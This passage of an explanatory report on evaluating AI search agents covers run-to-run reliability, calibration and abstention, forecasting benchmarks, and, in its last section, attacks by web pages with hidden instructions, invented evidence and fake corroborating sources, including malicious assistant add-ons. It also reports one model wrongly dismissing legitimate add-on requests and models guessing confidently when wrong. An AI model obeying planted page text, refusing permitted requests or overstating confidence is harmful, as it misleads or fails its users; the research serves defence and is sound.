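Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. They also report on the tracker that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

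The results for Google's models are more favourable. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months apart, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and overall reliability from 0.74 to 0.84. Reliability had less room to rise, since even the agent that got only 12.9% of GAIA questions right scored 0.69, partly because the tests of tool failures and format changes were easy to pass. A fairer comparison is that accuracy covered 61% of the distance to a perfect score and reliability covered 38%. Reliability still improved more slowly, but the gap is proportionally smaller than the raw scores suggest.

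The overall score also depends on how much weight each part gets. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that equal weights won't suit every use. Someone checking a drug dose would care far more about whether the answer changes between runs than whether the cost does, so they should look at the separate measures.

### Will better models be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that until agents are right every time, accuracy alone can't distinguish agents like the two invented ones. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they don't think developers can therefore just improve accuracy and let reliability follow. They argue that agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

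The objection is partly right about consistency, even when accuracy is below 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its true outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is at least a⁵.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Chance of five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% to 80% |
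| 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra's BrowseComp score) | 0.69 | 64% to 91.5% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% to 99% |

The minimum possible consistency rises steadily with accuracy. But an agent with 91.5% accuracy could still either answer nearly all of those questions correctly five times in a row or fail to do so on more than a third of them, and the only way to find out is to repeat the runs. Accuracy is also much lower on the open requests people actually make, as the EverydayBench results show.

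The objection is weaker for robustness, because a high score on one wording doesn't guarantee any minimum score on another. An agent could in principle get 99% of a benchmark's questions right and do badly when people ask the same questions in their own words. However, the latest models generally handled rewording somewhat better than older ones, so capability does seem to help.

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say that agents doing high-stakes work without human review would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their results would bring perfect reliability within three years, but they don't believe it, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Nobody has tested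 that expectation, and developers have released stronger models since May, when the newest model in the study came out.

### How far the results apply

Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and neither focuses on medicine or law. Rabanser and colleagues used one agent design for each benchmark, so the same model could be more or less reliable in a different harness. They did not test deliberate attacks, such as web pages written to mislead the agent. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

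Faults in the test software can also affect consistency scores. While checking their GAIA set-up, the team found that a missing component had made the agent fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet. Failing the same tasks every time would have raised its consistency score. The team also found three ways for the agent to reach the answer key, including through online copies, and blocked them for the final version.

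### Repeating and rewording your own tests

The tenants' advice service could run each of its 200 real requests once to estimate accuracy, then run 40 of them, chosen at random, five more times. For each of the 40, an adviser could also write or collect five other wordings and check that none changes what the tenant is asking. Other tenants' emails about the same problem would be better than paraphrases by a language model.

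The service should then compare how often results differ between wordings with how often they differ when the wording stays the same. If two runs of the same wording disagree 10% of the time, and two runs of different wordings disagree 18% of the time, the change in wording accounts for roughly eight percentage points of the disagreement and chance accounts for the rest.

Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each on an agent that answers questions about a company's products. The ten answers to each question make 45 possible pairs. An LLM judge first sets aside the pairs that convey the same answer, so that people can concentrate on real disagreements.

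Five runs are enough to show that an agent is very inconsistent, but too few to tell which of two agents with similar accuracy is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, who calculated that with 500 tasks, it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point difference in accuracy and about 36 to detect a one-point difference.

Repeating or rewording tasks can't make up for having too few of them. For an agent that is 80% accurate, 130 independent tasks would give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Running 26 tasks five times each also takes 130 runs, but if the agent solves the same tasks every time, the four extra runs of each task add no information and the standard error is 7.8 points. An evaluator who mainly wants to know an agent's accuracy should add new tasks before repeating or rewording existing ones.

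## Can the agent tell when it does not know?

If the agent finds the regulator's recall notice but can't tell whether the parent's car seat falls within the dates it covers, it should say so instead of picking an answer. Researchers use the term abstention for declining to answer, or handing the question to a person, when the evidence is insufficient. To abstain at the right times, an agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of how likely each of its answers is to be right.

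In tests up to mid-2026, search agents were often very confident in wrong answers. This is probably partly due to how developers train and test them, since the usual scoring gives no credit for "I don't know". The main exception is forecasting, where the best AI systems now estimate the probabilities of future events about as accurately as the best human forecasters.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

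Calibration error measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a set of 289 Chinese-language questions modelled on BrowseComp, uses five bins, starting with 0–20%.

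Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the agent's confidence in each answer, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An agent that always says "50%" scores 0.25.

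Here are three invented agents that each answer ten questions and get eight right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 100% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 90% for the right answers, 40% for the wrong ones | 0.16 | 1 | 0.04 |

The third agent is less well calibrated than the first, but a user who ignores its answers with confidence below 50% will avoid every mistake. Its calibration is also easy to fix, because an evaluator with enough past results can work out how often it is right when it says "90%" or "40%". This correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the agent gave them all the same confidence. It is therefore worrying that newer models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests were better calibrated but, on GAIA, no better at discrimination.

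### What search does to confidence

Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that search makes calibration worse, citing DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it. But its accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%, which probably explains the larger error. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. Its confidence would then have fallen with search, but by less than its accuracy did. OpenAI's deep research product, which searched repeatedly while DeepSeek's searched once, had both the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%).

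In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one given extra training in using it. To keep the comparison fair, they measured average confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
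| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model was already confident in its wrong answers before it could search, and search made it more confident in them. Running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because search results are noisy and ambiguous, whereas a program gives definite feedback. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the amount of noise. The result also does not show that search worsened calibration overall. On Natural Questions, the trained version was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without tools, and extra right answers narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

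Much larger models are also overconfident. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 300 difficult questions written by Korean speakers and found calibration errors from 17.7% to 77.4%. The most accurate agent doesn't necessarily have the most trustworthy confidence. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 45.7%, but its calibration error was 31.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest calibration error but answered only 30.0% of the questions correctly.

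Lee and colleagues did not run the agents without search, so their results can't show whether search caused the overconfidence. Measured overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. An agent that always says "75%" would look well calibrated on an easier set and very overconfident on this one. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own questions.

### Questions with no answer to find

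Some questions can't be answered however long the agent searches. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable for one of these reasons:

- Nobody knows the answer yet, as with "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- The question rests on a false premise, as with "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
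- The question leaves out something essential, as with "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

They matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject, such as how many cubs a tiger has. Nine models then attempted all the questions, with and without search.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
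| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – missing information | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Xie and colleagues describe this as a gain of 24.0% in right answers and a loss of 12.8% in correct abstentions. Those are relative changes, equivalent to a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0.

Even seven points overstates the loss for most of the models. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The published average without search also looks about a point too high, since the nine models' figures average 53.6%.) A drop of two or three points is hard to interpret because the LLM judge that decided what counted as abstaining agreed with people 84% of the time.

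The larger problem is that the models answered about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search. They did worst when information was missing, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that agents seldom ask what a user means. As o4-mini's search limit rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but its abstention rate kept falling.

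Whether an agent abstains seems to depend more on what it finds than on how much it searches. Xie and colleagues use "negative evidence" to mean pages that indicate a question can't be answered, for example because scientists don't know the answer or because the question's premise is false. The six models in this comparison abstained 89% to 99% of the time when the pages retrieved for an unanswerable question contained only negative evidence, but only 16% to 20% of the time when the pages contained only material that seemed to support an answer. Negative evidence made up just 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents, because people mostly write about what they know.

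This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Many pages say that a famous unsolved problem is unsolved, and a model may recognise the problem without reading any of them. When the researchers added ten artificial pages of negative evidence per question to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. But the search tool may have ranked the new pages too low for them to reach the models, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two results.

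Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised the average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases. Evaluators should also test some questions late in a conversation, because GPT-4o-mini abstained less often after a series of answerable questions. A tenant might ask an advice service several questions it can answer before asking one it can't.

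### Why the usual marking rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because their tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Abstaining scores 0, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score.

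Suppose two agents can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets six right. If only correct answers count, the guesser scores higher, 76 to 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the other agent gave none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Search doesn't remove this incentive, because when a search fails, guessing still has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from how answers are graded. Developers can use different rewards in training from those in public benchmarks.

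### How sure an agent should be before it answers

A better rule takes the costs into account. Suppose a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining is worth nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p(B + L) > L, so the agent should answer only if

p > L/(B + L).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. Different answers to the same question can also have different thresholds. Wrongly ruling out a recall does more harm than wrongly reporting one, so the agent should need much stronger evidence to say "no recall" than to report one.

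Abstaining often has its own value, V, which could be positive if the agent passes the question to a helpful expert or negative if the delay does harm. The threshold is then (L + V)/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 9, referral to an expert with V = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. For someone who faces eviction tomorrow morning and can't reach an adviser, V may be well below zero, and a less certain answer may be better than none.

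Kalai and colleagues propose building the rule into ordinary benchmarks. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is the same rule with B = 1. The penalty is 9 for t = 0.9 and 3 for t = 0.75, although the paper misprints the latter as 2. An evaluator can ask the same questions at several values of t and check whether the agent becomes more selective as the penalty rises. This directly tests the agent's decision whether to answer, without asking for a confidence figure.

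The costs can change which of two searchers looks better. Lee and colleagues gave 60 of their questions to Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 |

Under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, GPT-5.5 easily outscores the people. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, they tie at two points each, and with any larger penalty the people do better. At a penalty of 9, the people score −54 and GPT-5.5 scores −190, so neither is worth relying on. All 44 of the people's missing answers came from running out of time, and they might have guessed if the rules had encouraged it, so these scores don't show that people are better judges of their own knowledge.

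### Training an agent to abstain

Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multi-step questions from Wikipedia. When trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model abstained on 1.2% of questions and got about 44% wrong, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

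The obvious remedy, a small fixed reward for abstaining, can train a model to refuse almost every question. Without the usual preliminary training on worked examples, a reward of only 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. A model that rarely succeeds at first gets more reward by refusing every time, so it never learns to search.

The paper's own method, AWA-RL, gives each question a different reward for abstaining. It first estimates p, how often the model gets that question right without abstaining. The basic reward is 1 − p^γ, so the reward is higher for questions the model usually gets wrong. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the training encourages answering, and a further adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts abstaining too often. The table restates the results, averaged over three question sets, as outcomes per 1,000 questions. All four versions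 had the preliminary training.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 458 | 159 | 383 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 426 | 133 | 441 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which lost 23 right answers but avoided 157 wrong ones. The share of the model's remaining answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 15% of the benefit from a right one. But their setting suits fairly low stakes, because once the harm exceeds about 70% of the benefit, the fixed reward of 0.8 and AWA-RL with γ = 1 both do better.

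No version was right on more than about 75% of the questions it answered. A user who needs 90% accuracy could not rely on any of them without some other signal to identify the safer answers. The method has also had little testing beyond this one model. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to refuse more often on subjects that models know poorly, such as minority cultures. This might most affect people who have the fewest other sources.

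Training can also target the confidence figure itself. Xuan and colleagues rewarded right answers and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. On average, this penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so exaggerating lowers the expected reward. Using this and a related reward, they cut calibration error by up to 68% and improved discrimination by up to 17%, both in relative terms. Discrimination, which users need most to find errors, improved less. The models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

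### Selective answering and conformal prediction

An evaluator who can't retrain the agent can still decide which of its answers to use. In selective answering, the agent answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually means fewer answers and fewer errors among them. A threshold doesn't help with an agent that always reports 80% confidence, because that agent will answer either everything or nothing.

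Suppose the tenants' advice service tries a threshold on 200 past questions. The agent answers 120 and gets six wrong, an error rate of 5%. The service can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 10%. If it tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best, even that 10% bound is too optimistic. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that ordinary thresholds don't generally control the error rate among accepted answers. One method it describes, COIN, chooses the threshold using an upper bound on the error rate.

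Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible answers to each question, guaranteed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The evaluator first collects questions with known answers and scores how implausible the model finds each right answer, for example as one minus the probability the model assigns to it. The evaluator then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the cut-off, as in Goo and colleagues' method for citation checkers. With 99 questions and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th score. For a new question, the set contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

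If only one answer remains, the agent gives it; otherwise, it can abstain or ask for more information. The guarantee holds because, if the new question is like the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when placed among the other 99 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90.

The 90% applies to all questions together, not just to the ones the agent answers. If 60 of 100 sets contain a single answer, and the right answer is missing from ten sets, all ten could be among those 60. The agent would then be wrong on one in six of the questions it answers.

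The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the ones used for calibration, and live questions may differ. For example, the sets might contain the right answer for 95% of ordinary tenancy questions but only 60% of questions about very recent law. If recent law makes up one-seventh of the calibration questions, the overall figure is 90%. If Parliament then passes a housing act and half of the tenants ask about it, the figure falls to 77.5%, although neither the agent nor the cut-off has changed. Selective answering has the same weakness, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) claims no guarantee for its tuned threshold when the questions change.

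Sometimes the questions stay the same but what the model reads changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them answers from other AI agents. When those answers were unanimous and wrong, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. A check for unusual questions would have missed this problem. Several web pages that repeat the same mistake could affect a search agent similarly, although the experiment didn't test this.

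The advice service could limit the problem by having an adviser regularly mark a random sample of recent questions, then resetting the cut-off. The problem could still arise between checks.

### Forecasting questions

Evaluators can also ask about events that haven't happened yet. No page contains the answer, so the agent can't find or remember it, and evaluators can use the Brier score to grade its probability once the result is known. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, does this continuously. According to Epoch AI, its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from databases of figures such as share prices. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

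In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.096 compared with about 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best models (*Foresight Arena*, 2026). In spring 2026 they still led on market questions by 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which writes search queries, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

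But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for how the questions have changed since then. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

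*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, supports part of this objection. It finds that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the market price they were given. But the two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the humans hadn't clearly added anything to the price either. Copying a good price gives a user a good probability, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market, such as whether a particular tenant's notice is valid.

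Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is far from statistically significant. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of roughly three points, so either side could still have a modest advantage, but a gap near 20 points is very unlikely. The top four individual forecasters were all human.

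Tests on events that have already happened are quicker but less trustworthy, because the search tool may return pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test, in which an AI system narrowly beat the superforecasters, scoring 0.108 to their 0.111 (lower is better). Later information had leaked into 1.65% of the system's search results, which could be enough to explain such a small margin.

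These results show that AI systems can express uncertainty well when the test rewards it, but not that an ordinary search agent will do so for the parent. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but thinks we still need to learn how far this extends to less traditional ones. The parent's question also involves a different kind of uncertainty, because whether the recall covers the seat is already settled and the agent has to judge whether its own search missed a page. A system could be very good at estimating the chance of an interest-rate cut and still fail to recognize that it never found the November notice.

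An organisation can build its own forecasting test from any calendar of upcoming events. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) had four models research all 104 matches and give probabilities before kick-off, and compared these with bookmakers' odds. The advice service could do the same with court rulings and rule changes due in the next few months, and ask its advisers for probabilities too. It would have to wait for the results, and would probably need a hundred or more events to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

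## What happens when web pages are written to mislead the agent?

Once the parent knows about the recall, they will probably ask the agent which car seat to buy instead. The seller of a poor seat could try to influence the answer by publishing a page with hidden text that tells any AI reading it to recommend the seat, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. The seller could also use a false-evidence attack, such as publishing an invented crash-test result without telling the agent what to recommend. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which manipulated content produces the outcome the attacker wanted.

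*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who lost about $2,500 after ChatGPT supplied code from an unreliable GitHub page and the code exposed the developer's private key.

The best recent models ignore nearly all injected instructions in their developers' tests. False evidence is harder to resist. In 2026, several widely used models often recommended an invented product when three fake pages all praised it.

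### Why resisting instructions isn't enough

An agent can follow a simple rule of ignoring any instructions in a web page, because only the user gives it instructions. No such rule works for evidence, because the agent's job is to read claims on web pages and use them. It can reject a fake crash-test result only by noticing something wrong with the source or by checking the claim elsewhere.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a test framework called SearchGEO to compare two ways of misleading an agent. They hid text in the same parts of the same web pages, worded either as an instruction to recommend a product or as a false finding in its favour. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product in one of 44 cases (2.3%) with the instruction and eight of 44 (18.2%) with the false finding. The other 12 models rarely recommended the product with either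 version, so the comparison depends mainly on one model. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which never followed injected instructions when it could choose its own searches but was still misled by other kinds of unreliable page.

### How SearchGEO works

SearchGEO has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each question calls for a recommendation, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes, and the attacker promotes a made-up brand. The agent's search tool returns up to ten real Google results saved earlier. In the attack runs, the tool replaces the top result, or the top three, with manipulated ones. The agent's first search always returns these results, but if it later searches for something less closely related, it gets clean results from the live web.

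Each of the 13 models answered every question once with no manipulation and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 264 attack cases per model. An LLM judge counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the brand, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". No model recommended the brand in the clean runs, so the manipulated pages must have caused the recommendations under attack.

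| Attack | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false finding | 2.4% | 0% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2% | 0% | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
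| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 2.3% | 31.8% | 65.9% |
| All six attacks | 13.4% | 0.8% | 9.1% | 31.4% |

Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These averages weight all attacks equally, although a real attacker would have no reason to keep using ones that rarely work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was fooled 9.1% of the time on average, but almost a third of the time by the most effective attack. A buyer should therefore look at a model's worst result as well as its average.

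Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect record is also less conclusive than it looks. It faced each attack only 44 times, and an attack with a 6% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 44 times. All the models also saw the same pages, so none were tailored to fool Claude.

Across all models and attacks, the average success rate was about 22% for consumer technology and 19% for law, compared with 7% for health and 5% for finance. Chen and colleagues worded the legal questions to ask how to do something, so that a branded service could be part of the answer. A question about how much notice a landlord must give leaves less room for an advertisement, so these rates don't show that legal questions in general are riskier than medical ones.

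### Sources that only seem independent

Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three fake pages that seemed to come from independent sources. The attack succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases respectively. Extra copies of a single fake page made little difference.

Agreement between sources is good evidence when the sources are independent. If an honest reviewer wrongly praises a bad car seat 10% of the time, three independent reviewers will all do so only 0.1% of the time. But a seller who writes all three reviews can make them agree every time. Counting sources therefore doesn't help an agent much unless it can also work out who produced them.

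For 11 of the 13 models, three misleading pages that cited one another were at least as effective as three that didn't. In principle, the pages that cited one another should be easier to see through, because their citations all lead back to one page. The models apparently treated the citations as further support.

The fake pages may not need to rank first. Three of them misled the agent 77% of the time at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. Chen and colleagues conclude that position doesn't matter, but with about 44 cases at each position, they could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

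### Partial successes and self-checks

An attack can fail to win a recommendation and still change the answer, for example by getting the brand onto a list of options. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (matches the reference answer) to 1 (says what the attacker wanted). Of the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% produced an answer that scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's clean answer. Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation between runs, since 2.5% of failed hidden-instruction attacks showed them too, but the difference is still more than 12 percentage points.

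It would help if the agent could check its own answer for signs of manipulation. For the consumer-technology questions, Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate the credibility of its own answers from 0 to 1. They also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers without telling it whether there had been an attack.

| | Number of answers | Model's rating of its own answers | Separate auditor's rating |
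|---|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 669 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Attack succeeded | 189 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The models rated their corrupted answers about twice as highly as the auditor did. They still rated these answers lower than their other answers, so self-checking has some value, but the separate auditor distinguished the two groups much better. Part of the gap between the models and the auditor may exist because most of the corrupted answers came from the more easily fooled models, which may also be more lenient when they rate anything.

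### SafeSearch: one bad page among good ones

SafeSearch covers a wider range of harms than SearchGEO. Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases, 60 each for injected instructions, harmful output, biased content, advertising and misinformation. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable page, and the test software added it to the end of the five real results from the agent's first search. They tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier in up to three set-ups:

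- a fixed workflow that searches for the user's exact words once and passes on the results;
- an agent that decides for itself whether to search, up to three times;
- a simple deep research agent that breaks the question into parts and searches in up to three rounds.

GPT-4.1-mini was misled in 90.5% of cases in the fixed workflow, 77.8% when it chose its own searches, and 57.4% as a deep research agent. The 90.5% rate was the highest in the study. The lowest was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it chose its own searches. Misinformation was the most effective kind of bad content and injected instructions were among the least effective, which fits the SearchGEO results.

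These rates are high partly because of how the team selected the cases. They kept a case only if its bad page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, that behaved safely without the page. This sensibly removes attacks that couldn't fool anyone, but it makes the remaining ones more effective than a typical bad page, so the rates can't be compared directly with SearchGEO's.

People may not notice when an attack works. Among agents that chose their own searches, an LLM judge rated the answers 92.2 out of 100 for apparent helpfulness when the misleading page was present and 91.4 when it wasn't.

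### Defences help some agents more than others

Chen and colleagues tested two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. The first added a long warning, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP, that told the agent to examine its sources and treat web content as potentially hostile. The second ran the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with its standard settings and a few adjustments for the test.

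| Model | No defence | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models but didn't make any of them safe. On Gemini 3 Flash, it stopped every hidden false finding, yet pages that cited one another still misled the agent 68.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% without the warning. The warning told agents to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and three fake pages can appear to meet that requirement.

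OpenClaw helped two models and slightly hurt the third. The imitation authority misled Gemini 3 Flash 59.1% of the time inside OpenClaw, up from 27.3%. Chen and colleagues don't know which part of OpenClaw caused this. Resistance to attack, like accuracy, therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

In SafeSearch, a brief warning did very little to reduce the attacks' success rate. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results first roughly halved it, though the screening caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. GPT-4.1-mini could thus recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it often used such pages when answering a question, even after a warning.

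More searching also seemed to help. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini use all nine permitted searches, instead of letting it stop sooner, the rate at which it was misled fell from 74% to 37%. But SafeSearch puts the bad page only in the first set of results, so every later search adds only clean pages. A determined seller would also write misleading pages for the agent's likely follow-up searches.

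### Rejecting legitimate sources

An agent that distrusted every page would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless. Evaluators therefore also need to measure the false rejection rate, which is how often an agent dismisses something legitimate as fake or unsafe.

Chen and colleagues measured both in a smaller test about OpenClaw "skills", which are add-ons that let the assistant do jobs such as booking travel or running a payroll. Installing a malicious skill could do real damage. Two models that did very well in the main test failed in opposite ways.

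| Ten requests for a skill to install | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as illegitimate | 8 | 0 |
| No attack: gave no useful answer | 10 | 0 |
| Three fake pages: recommended the fake skill | 0 | 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini had fallen for only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test, but here it accepted every fake skill and supplied the command to install it. Chen and colleagues think it relied largely on prior knowledge in the main test, where it made fewer than 1.4 searches per question. That may explain the difference, because prior knowledge works for established products such as password managers, but a model has little of it about new add-ons. The weakness extended beyond OpenClaw. In 18 similar requests about three assistants' add-ons, including six about OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fakes, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and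 Claude accepted none.

Claude's false rejections look more specific. It made none in three clean requests about another assistant or in eight about ordinary developer tools. When four of the OpenClaw requests asked for something less risky, such as a summary of flight prices instead of an automatic booking, it stopped calling OpenClaw illegitimate, though it gave a useful answer to only one. These samples are far too small to estimate how often either model fails in general use, but they show that a model with a good attack success rate can have a serious fault that the rate doesn't measure.

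### From success rate to risk

Both SearchGEO and SafeSearch make sure that the agent receives manipulated pages. A success rate of 31.4% therefore doesn't mean that 31.4% of answers are corrupted in everyday use. The probability of a corrupted answer is

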